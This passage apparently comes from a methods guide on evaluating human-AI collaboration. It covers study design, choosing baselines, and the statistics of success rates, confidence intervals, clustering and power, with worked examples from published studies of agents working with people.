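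Neither result shows that a delay changes task success, but a delay can change it when the session has a time limit. Over 20 replies, a 20-second delay uses almost seven minutes of a ten-minute session, while a two-second delay uses 40 seconds. Researchers should give two agents the same delay if they want to compare what the agents say, and run each at its normal speed if they want to compare finished products.

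Shao and colleagues tested the effect of turn-taking by having 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts use the same agent in two versions of Collaborative Gym. The first version let people send messages or edit the shared work at any time. The second made the person and the agent alternate, and locked the screen during the agent's turn. Satisfaction was higher in the first version, at 3.95 compared with 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 compared with 3.55 for data analysis. The quality of the work, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.03 and 0.02 higher. In each group, 14 of the 20 people (70%) preferred the first version, which is not enough to rule out chance.

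When a session limits the number of steps, talking to the user leaves an agent fewer steps for the task. With simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99.0% of travel plans when it worked alone but only 67.7% when it could also consult the user. With human participants, Shao and colleagues got a result in every session, which they attribute to people making sure the work was finished. A tight limit can therefore penalize an agent for asking a question that a real user would have welcomed.

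Pay affects how hard people try to make up for an agent's mistakes. CB2 gave both players a base payment plus a bonus for every point the pair scored, so a leader had a reason to cancel a bad instruction, write a clearer one or fetch the card. Such help probably raises weak agents' scores the most, which narrows the differences between agents. On some maps, one player can complete one or two sets alone, so leaders may have scored part of the agent pairs' 3.15 points without the agent's help.

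A joint bonus is still better than flat pay if real users would also care about the result, but researchers should record how much of the work each partner did. During Suhr and Artzi's 11 rounds, the leader's steps per completed set fell from 10.0 to 8.9, while the follower's rose from 14.8 to 15.3. This shift is better evidence of a more useful agent than the score alone.

### Decisions to make before collecting data

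Researchers can *preregister* a study by filing a dated plan before they collect any data. Without a plan, they can make choices after seeing which ones favour the new agent, often unintentionally.

Researchers should specify in the plan when data collection ends. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the researchers test for a difference after every 100 conversations, up to 500, and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. They will declare a winner about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single test. They can prevent this by fixing the number of conversations or using a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks. Tan and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 211 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

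The plan also needs rules for exclusions and dropouts. Tan and colleagues removed 63 of 309 participants because their typical delay was more than 20% above the assigned one. This rule has the advantage of depending on the software's timing rather than on what people thought of the replies. However, it allows 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the two-second group and four seconds in the 20-second group, so it is not equally strict for everyone. Jones and colleagues excluded nobody under their limits for very short messages and very fast replies, but they left out the 59 of their 168 participants who failed to finish.

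Finally, the plan should name one main outcome. Tan and colleagues asked for seven ratings of the replies. If delay had no effect and the ratings were independent, at least one would still have a p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by seven, for a threshold of about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is at that threshold, and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) does not meet it.

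Even the choice of statistical test can decide a result. Godazgar and colleagues predicted that people would keep more points for themselves in two-player deals with "AI" partners. They preregistered a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.044. The usual two-sided test gave p = 0.089. They reported both and did not claim support for the prediction. If they had chosen the test after seeing the data and reported only the first figure, readers could not have known.

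Researchers who plan their analyses in advance can still follow up a surprise. Godazgar and colleagues had not planned to examine deals that all three players accepted, so they labelled that analysis exploratory. To confirm a pattern found this way, researchers need new conversations, because the ones in which they found it are not an independent test.

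## What should the human-agent pair be compared with?

Researchers also have to decide in advance what to compare the pair with, because whether a 66% success rate is good depends on how people would have done otherwise. Suppose a new agent helps people work out which tax allowances they can claim. A conversation succeeds if the person ends up with the correct list, and 66% of conversations succeed. The table shows this rate alongside the five usual comparisons, using invented numbers.

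| Compared with | Success rate | New agent's lead | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier agent, with similar people | 51% | 15 points | Whether the new agent is an improvement |
| A pair of people (the person and a trained adviser) | 78% | −12 points | Whether the agent could replace the adviser |
| The person alone | 42% | 24 points | Whether the agent is better than no help |
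| The agent alone, given all the facts | 85% | −19 points | How much gets lost in conversation |
| The person with ordinary tools (a search engine and the official guidance) | 68% | −2 points | Whether the agent adds anything to what people already have |

A tax office that replaced its advisers with this agent would serve people worse, and one that added it to its website would change almost nothing, even though the agent's developer could truthfully announce a 15-point gain. Given the 85% result, a form that collects the facts and passes them to the agent may be worth trying, if people can fill it in correctly.

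Some of these comparisons need to be described more exactly. The success rate of a pair of people depends on who they are, as the human pairs in the two OneCommon studies showed. "The agent alone" can mean an agent that has all the person's information, as in the table, which gives an estimate of what a perfect exchange of information could achieve. It can also mean an agent that has only the person's opening request, as in Collaborative Gym, which shows whether talking to the person helped. Ordinary tools change over time, and for many people they now include a chatbot.

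### People and models in both roles

A comparison with human pairs can show that an agent is a worse partner without showing why. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, separated the possible reasons by having both people and a model play each role in a matching game. The *director* saw 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The *matcher* had the same 12 pictures plus four others, and had to put the right ones in the same order. Both could write as much as they liked. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and accuracy was the share of baskets in the right position.

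The baskets have no obvious names, so partners have to agree on descriptions. One human pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. People knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
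| Person | Person | 32 | About 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | About 85% | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

If Zeng and colleagues had tested only human pairs and pairs of models, they would have seen the models start ahead and gradually fall behind, but they would have missed the drop in accuracy of about 46 points over the game in the third row. If they had tested only human pairs and one kind of mixed pair, they could not have told whether the model was bad at describing, understanding, or both.

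Testing all four pairings of human and GPT-5.2 directors and matchers showed that the effect of who fills one role depends on who fills the other. Replacing a human matcher with GPT-5.2 worsened the trend by 5.1 points per round when the director was a person, but improved it by 10 points when the director was GPT-5.2.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. In later rounds, the GPT-5.2 director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which hurt both human and GPT-5.2 matchers. With people, it also kept adding new words to its descriptions, while human directors reused theirs. Some human matchers asked it questions at first and then apparently gave up. A GPT-5.2 matcher occasionally placed the right basket even when the description was wrong, presumably because the two copies made similar mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous figures, partners swapped roles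 every round, so the overall accuracy for mixed pairs combines results from both roles.

The results may depend on reasoning being turned off. Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 pairs at three levels of reasoning, and their accuracy in the fourth round was 92%, 92% and 100%, compared with 77% without reasoning. Because accuracy did not rise steadily in these runs, they saw no sign of growing mutual understanding, but the pairs started at 92% or higher and had little room to improve. The decline seen without reasoning was mostly absent. They did only one or two runs at each level, and none with people, so it is unclear whether a reasoning model would also direct a human matcher better.

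### The agent alone

Most published scores for language models come from tests without a human partner. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested how well these scores predict results with people. They used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. In the main study, 650 people recruited on Prolific each answered three questions alone and nine with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned $5.00 for taking part, plus $0.10 for each correct answer.

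GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. When people worked with the models, the lead shrank to nine points, or to five if people had to try each question themselves first. Someone choosing between the models based on their solo scores would have greatly overestimated how much more GPT-4o would help.

The models' scores without a human partner also depended on the answer format. Averaged across subjects and models, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 points when the models could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when they could write a full answer. About half of the apparent gap between the exam and live use therefore came from the exam's answer format.

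Even with full answers, the model's accuracy on a question poorly predicted people's accuracy on it with the model's help, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that, even allowing for the small number of answers per question, the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if people with the model were as accurate on each question as the model alone. Adding people's unaided accuracy as a predictor raised the correlation to at most 0.63, which leaves about 60% of the variation between questions unexplained.

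Much of the loss in accuracy happened before the model answered. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. The model had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related question instead or left out a necessary detail. People also corrected some of the models' errors, especially Llama's, which helps explain why the gap between the models narrowed.

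People who tried a question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates applied to everyone, the chatbot would help people who get less than 84% of questions right on their own and hurt those who get more. Some of the corrections may have come from trying again, as no one tried again without the chatbot for comparison.

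### Medical advice with and without a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) compares the human-agent pair with both the agent alone and people using ordinary tools. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

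| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People with their usual methods | Higher than with a model | About the same as with a model |

People using their usual methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a model, which implies that somewhat under half of them named one. No model made a detectable difference to people's choice of what to do. The models had good medical knowledge, but access to them did not help people in the study.

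Accuracy fell at two points, during the conversation and when the person answered afterward. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. People's answers then included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

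The models alone reached 95% with a complete written description, which a patient at home does not have. Patients therefore could not match that score simply by using the model better. Bean and colleagues' result shows that the model needs to get better at asking for missing symptoms and at explaining which of its suggestions matters most, not that patients should let it decide.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

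A pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the agent alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often this happens by combining 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and all of them measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most involved decisions with a fixed set of options, and in over 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and the person decided, so few resembled long conversations.

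Two of the tasks they discuss show how the choice of comparison matters. The same group of researchers ran both with the same design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Together, against the person | Together, against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

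AI advice helped people with both tasks, but for hotel reviews, leaving the decision to the AI would have been better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

The meta-analysis combined experiments with different measures using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Pairs also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks. On tasks such as writing, they did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

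Comparing the pair with the better of the person and the agent working alone is slightly unfair to the pair if researchers use the same data to pick the better one. Suppose the person, the agent and the pair each have a true success rate of 60%, and researchers test each on 100 tasks. The higher of the two solo rates will average nearly 63% by chance, so the pair will seem almost three points worse on average. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of tasks to pick the better solo performer and another for the comparison.

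Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons with people alone. The results were similar, at 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of these experiments can show that AI helped people but not whether the AI would have done as well without them.

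### Repeating a trial when nobody wants to work without AI

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) compared software developers' work with and without AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. The study measured time rather than success, and tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

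METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data are too unreliable to show how much AI now helps. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

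The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably led more of them to decline. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, which averages 35% if the tasks are equally long. If the developer holds back every task of the second kind, the measured saving will be only 10%.

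Some developers also left tasks unfinished if they could not use AI for them. If those were the slowest tasks, dropping them would make work without AI look faster than it was. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

It is hard to say how much larger the true speedup is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall speedup in the data at 6%, and at about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The first trial may have had the same problem to some degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones that were hard to define.

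METR has since tried a design in which everyone has AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Under this design, participants did not have to give up AI and could not hold back a task. But the pilot covers only one task, and it does not measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

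### Older models, unpractised users and artificial tasks

One objection to all of these results is that newer models would do better. This is largely right for the METR trial, since a 19% slowdown in early 2025 is weak evidence about developers now. It is less convincing for the study by Bean and colleagues. Their models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so more medical knowledge could add at most five points. A newer model would have to improve the conversation instead. It may well do so, but Bean and colleagues point out that higher scores for models working alone might just widen the gap between those scores and their results with users.

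The meta-analyses suggest that the gap extends beyond one generation of models. The 2026 update covers mostly different and more recent studies than the first, and pairs still did worse than the better of the two partners working alone. However, it includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. People can also succeed more often with a better agent while falling further behind what that agent does alone, so the two comparisons can move in opposite directions as agents improve.

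Participants may also not have known how to use the models well. In support of this, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, although the two groups may have had different tasks. Professional expertise does not seem to be enough. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with either a model or their conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although it did well alone. The physicians may have had little practice with the model, so training could still have helped. This objection matters little for a service aimed at the public, because most of its users will have had no training either.

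Practice also does not always help. Zeng and colleagues' human matchers did worse, on average, with each round they played with the GPT-5.2 director, even though they were seeing the same baskets again.

Most of these studies used artificial, scripted tasks, which could have made the agents look better or worse. ChatBench participants were given a complete, well-written question and could type it in almost word for word. On the other hand, Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might have described it more carefully or read the answer more closely.

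METR's first trial avoided this problem by using work that developers were going to do anyway. But this also let developers choose which tasks to submit, which became a serious problem once they relied on AI. Fixed tasks remove that choice but miss one of the ways AI can help, because people with AI may take on different work. METR therefore distinguishes between AI's effects on tasks people already did, on new tasks, and on the value of their work. In its May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers put the change in value at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts the true figure is that large.

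## How large is a relative gain, and how certain is it?

A comparison produces two success rates, but announcements often give only the relative gain. Suppose one new agent raises the success rate from 20% to 30% and another raises it from 60% to 90%. The developers of each can truthfully announce a 50% improvement, but the first agent succeeds in 10 more conversations per 100 and the second in 30 more.

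### Four measures of the same gain

Call the success rate of the system compared against $p_0$ and the new agent's $p_1$. The *absolute gain* is $p_1 - p_0$, in percentage points. The *ratio of success rates* is $p_1/p_0$, and the *relative gain* is that ratio minus one. The *odds ratio* compares the number of successes per failure:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A success rate of 60% means 1.5 successes per failure and a rate of 90% means 9, so the odds ratio is 6. The last column of the table uses results from people playing with the 2021 agent and with SPC in the 2023 OneCommon study.

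| | From 20% to 30% | From 60% to 90% | From 55.6% to 68.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 10 points | 30 points | 13.2 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Relative gain | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 6.00 | 1.76 |
| Relative fall in failures | 12.5% | 75% | 30% |

The same increase in success rate produces a larger relative gain when an agent is compared with a weaker competitor. Five extra percentage points are a relative gain of 100% over a success rate of 5%, but only about 6% over a rate of 80%. An agent compared with one that succeeds 80% of the time cannot show a relative gain above 25%, even if it never fails.

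The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it measures the same change whether researchers count successes or failures, but people misread it. In the dialect comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English, after adjustment for age and other differences, but the agent succeeded only 1.28 times as often with them (50.6% against 39.4%).

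The absolute gain is the most useful figure for most decisions, because a shop can multiply it by its number of conversations. At 10,000 conversations a month, a gain of 13.2 percentage points would mean 1,320 more successes.

### A 20% gain in self-play and a 50% gain with people

*Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, the 2021 OneCommon paper, reports in its abstract a relative gain of 20% in self-play and 50% with people. In the detailed results, the relative gain in self-play also varied widely with how many dots the two players shared.

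| Test | Old agent | New agent | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, six shared dots | 83.5% | 90.9% | 7.4 points | 9% | 2.0 |
| Self-play, five shared dots | 66.0% | 74.7% | 8.7 points | 13% | 1.5 |
| Self-play, four shared dots | 50.7% | 62.4% | 11.7 points | 23% | 1.6 |
| People, four shared dots | 30.6% | 46.0% | 15.4 points | 50% | 1.9 |

With each row down the table, the old agent does worse and the relative gain rises. From the top row to the bottom, the absolute gain roughly doubles, while the relative gain grows more than fivefold. The odds ratio has no such trend and is about as high on the easiest self-play boards as with people. The abstract's 20% presumably refers to the boards with four shared dots. The average over all the self-play boards is 14%.

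The 50% is also much less certain than the self-play figures. Fried and colleagues report 718 live games across three kinds of partner, but not how many each kind played. If the games were split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the relative gain with people runs from 19% to 90%. That range includes 23%, so the study does not establish that the relative gain was larger with people.

### From counts to a confidence interval

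Chiu and colleagues give the number of games for each agent in the 2023 study, which is enough to calculate an interval. People succeeded in 66 of 96 games with SPC and 65 of 117 with the 2021 agent. For now, we assume that the games are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of another.

The *standard error* of a success rate is roughly how far the rate would typically fall from its true value if researchers repeated the study. With *n* games, it is

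$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For SPC this is √(0.6875 × 0.3125 / 96) = 0.047, and for the 2021 agent it is 0.046. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_0^2} = 0.066$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is 12.9 points, so the interval around the absolute gain of 13.2 points runs from 0.3 to 26.1.

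For the relative gain, the calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has far more room to rise. If $s_1$ of $n_1$ games and $s_0$ of $n_0$ games succeed, the standard error of the logarithm is

$$SE_{\log} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{s_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{s_0}-\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

The ratio is 1.2375, and its logarithm is 0.213, with a standard error of 0.108. The interval for the logarithm runs from 0.002 to 0.424, which converts to ratios from 1.00 to 1.53. The relative gain is thus 24%, with an interval from 0% to 53%. A similar calculation gives an odds ratio of 1.76, with an interval from 1.00 to 3.10.

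The p-value of a two-sided test is the probability that two equally good agents would differ by at least this much in either direction. It is 0.045 with the standard error above, 0.049 with one that assumes a common success rate, and 0.068 with a standard correction for small counts. If a single win with SPC had been a loss, the first figure would have been 0.067. Someone who uses a threshold of 0.05 could therefore reach either conclusion from these data. The interval is more informative because it shows that the gain could be negligible or about twice the reported size.

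### When the usual interval is too narrow

The method above relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each to see how often the intervals contained the true success rate. The intervals were usually too narrow, and even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

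The method fails completely when every conversation has the same outcome. In the coordination study with ten episodes per pair, one pair succeeded in all ten, and the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* for a single rate:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

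With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval for ten successes out of ten is 72% to 100%. A related method combines the Wilson intervals of two rates into an interval for the difference between them. It changes the OneCommon interval only slightly, to between 0.1 and 25.5 percentage points.

They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about the success rates made before seeing any data. If every rate from 0% to 100% is considered equally plausible beforehand, the OneCommon games give a probability of about 98% that SPC is better than the 2021 agent. The probability that it is better by at least five percentage points is about 89%, and by at least ten, about 67%. These probabilities are easier to use in a decision than a p-value, but they still depend on the assumption that the games are independent.

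### When is an agent as good as a person?

Chiu and colleagues describe SPC's success rate as comparable to that of human pairs, who won 50 of 74 games (67.6%). SPC's rate was 1.2 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +15 points, so SPC could be a much worse or much better partner than a person.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality, because small studies often miss real differences. If it were enough to call an agent comparable to people, the 2021 agent would also count as comparable. That agent did 12 points worse than human pairs, but the difference isn't significant because the interval, −26 to +2, includes zero.

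Researchers who want to claim that an agent matches people need an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test both whether the agent is worse by less than the margin and whether it is better by less than the margin. In practice, they check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.)

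The 90% interval for the difference between SPC and human pairs runs from −10.7 to +13.0 points, which supports equivalence with a margin of 15 points but not 10. A 15-point margin would be hard to defend because it is larger than the 13.2-point gain that the study presents as substantial. To show only that the agent is not much worse, researchers can run a *non-inferiority test*, which uses just the lower end of the interval. SPC narrowly fails this test with a margin of 10 points.

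Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. If human pairs and an agent both truly succeed 68% of the time, a study needs about 370 games of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 percentage points of each other. To show that they are within five points, it needs about 1,490 of each.

### Games by the same person

The 213 games with agents came from only 19 workers, or about 11 each. A worker who understands the game well will tend to win repeatedly, so the games are not fully independent. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the results of the same person are, from 0 (no more alike than results of different people) to 1 (always the same). If each person plays *m* games, clustering multiplies the variance of a success rate by the *design effect*:

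$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Chiu and colleagues do not report ρ. With *m* = 11 and a weak assumed correlation of ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.5, and the 213 games carry as much information as 142 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.5, or 22%. The interval for SPC's gain widens to between −2.6 and +29.0 points, which includes zero, so the gain is no longer statistically significant.

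That calculation overstates the uncertainty in this study. It applies when each worker plays with only one agent, so that one agent may get better workers by chance. The OneCommon workers appear to have played with both agents, in which case a skilled worker raises both success rates and has little effect on the gap between them. If workers differed only in general skill and split their games evenly, the variance of the gap would be slightly lower than for independent games (1 − ρ times as large).

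The true figure is probably in between. SPC's success rate rose with its partner's skill, while the 2021 agent's stayed about the same. The gap between them therefore seems to depend on the partner's skill, and comparing the two agents does not cancel out that effect.

Clustering also has a larger effect when a few people play most of the games. The *m* in the formula should then be an average weighted by the number of games each person played. Suppose nine people play five games each and a tenth plays 55. The ordinary average is 10, which would give a design effect of 1.45, but the weighted average is 32.5, which gives about 2.6.

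### Conversations about the same task

Results can also cluster by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for reading tests with several questions per passage. Accounting for the clustering tripled the standard error on one test, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on another.

Zhou and colleagues' live τ-bench study had about three conversations on each of 165 tasks, with a success rate of 63.6%. If all 495 conversations were independent, the 95% interval would be ±4.2 percentage points. If conversations on the same task always ended the same way, the study would have only 165 independent results, and the interval would be ±7.3 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3 between conversations on the same task, it would be ±5.4 points.

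Whether this adjustment is right depends on what the success rate is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on this, written for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, an agent's performance on exactly these tasks, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the larger population of similar tasks. Researchers have to allow for the chance that they picked unusually easy or hard tasks only when they are estimating generalized accuracy, so the simple formula makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

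If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, the τ-bench result would have a margin of error of ±3.5 points for those 165 tasks and ±5.4 points for similar tasks in general. A shop that wants to predict how an agent will handle next month's customers needs the wider interval.

### Three ways to account for clustering

Researchers with a record of who played each game can estimate the effect of clustering instead of assuming a value for ρ. One option is *mixed-effects logistic regression*, which models the odds of success in each game:

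$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{task}}$$

Here *x* is 1 for the new agent and 0 for the old one, *u* measures how good the person is, and *v* measures how easy the task is. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio. The model assumes that *u* and *v* follow bell curves and, in this simple form, that a person's skill helps equally with both agents. Researchers can drop the last assumption by letting β₁ vary between people, but 19 people are too few to estimate that variation well.

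The odds ratio from a mixed model describes the gain for a given person on a given task, and is somewhat larger than the one calculated from overall success rates. If people's log odds of success had a standard deviation of 1, an overall odds ratio of 1.76 would correspond to about 1.9 for each person. NIST reports that mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data.

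*Generalised estimating equations* estimate the average success rate across people without assuming a particular distribution of skill. Researchers guess how strongly one person's results are correlated, and the method corrects the standard errors using the observed variation. The correction works even if the guess is wrong, but only with many independent people; a common rule of thumb is at least 40. Seshadri and colleagues used this method for their American participants, about 220 people with four tasks each. For the 19 OneCommon workers, it would probably give intervals that are too narrow.

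A third option is to *resample by person*. A program draws 19 workers at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain using all the games of each worker drawn. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method needs no formula for how skill varies, but it assumes the 19 workers represent everyone who might have played. That is doubtful with so few people, and Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling methods also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

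If software assigned the agents at random, a *permutation test* avoids some of these problems. A program shuffles the agents' names among each worker's games many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. The test shows whether the agents differed for these workers, but not how they would do with other people. Games between two workers are harder to analyse by any of these methods, because each game is part of both workers' data.

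### How many conversations are enough?

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a gain that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the number of independent conversations needed for each agent is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

| True success rates | Absolute gain | Conversations per agent |
|---|---|---|
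| 60% and 80% | 20 points | About 80 |
| 55.6% and 68.8% | 13.2 points | About 210 |
| 60% and 70% | 10 points | About 350 |
| 60% and 65% | 5 points | About 1,470 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. The 2023 OneCommon study had 96 games with one agent and 117 with the other, about half of what it needed to detect a gain of 13.2 points reliably. At that study's rates of pay, the necessary 210 games with each agent would have cost roughly $460.

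If the true gain were exactly 13.2 points, a repeat study of the same size would have about an even chance of reaching p < 0.05. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn against calculating a study's power from its observed gain in this way. The observed gain may be a lucky result, so the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. It is better to plan for the smallest gain that would matter to users.

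For clustered data, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers assume a true gain and plausible differences between people and tasks, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and run the planned test on each. Power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. Researchers can also use the simulation to see whether recruiting more people or asking each person for more conversations would increase power more.

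Comparing two agents on the same tasks and with the same people can reduce the number of conversations needed. Miller advises comparing two models question by question, because a hard question tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them varies less. In one of his examples, this cuts the variance by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also recommends paired comparisons, and distinguishes the noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. A live study adds a third source of noise, the differences between people. It also can't match conversations as exactly, because a person who has solved a task with one agent already knows the answer when they meet the other. But each person can still talk to both agents, and each task can be used with both, as long as nobody sees the same task twice.

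### Why small studies exaggerate gains

A small study can reach statistical significance only if the observed gain is large. In the 2023 OneCommon study, the standard error was about 6.6 points, so any gain below 12.9 points would have been insignificant. If SPC's true gain were seven points, a study of that size would get a significant result less than a fifth of the time. Those significant gains would all be at least 1.8 times the true gain, and would average 16.5 points. With 1,000 games per agent, significant gains would average only 7.5 points.

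Card and colleagues call a significant result that exaggerates the true effect a *Type-M* error, for magnitude, and one that gets the sign wrong a *Type-S* error. If the true gain were only one point, about 5% of studies the size of the OneCommon one would show a significant difference, and in a third of those the worse agent would appear better.

A result that barely reaches significance in a small study is more likely to shrink than to grow when someone repeats it, especially if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. SPC's gain may therefore be exaggerated, but we can't confirm that because the true value is unknown.

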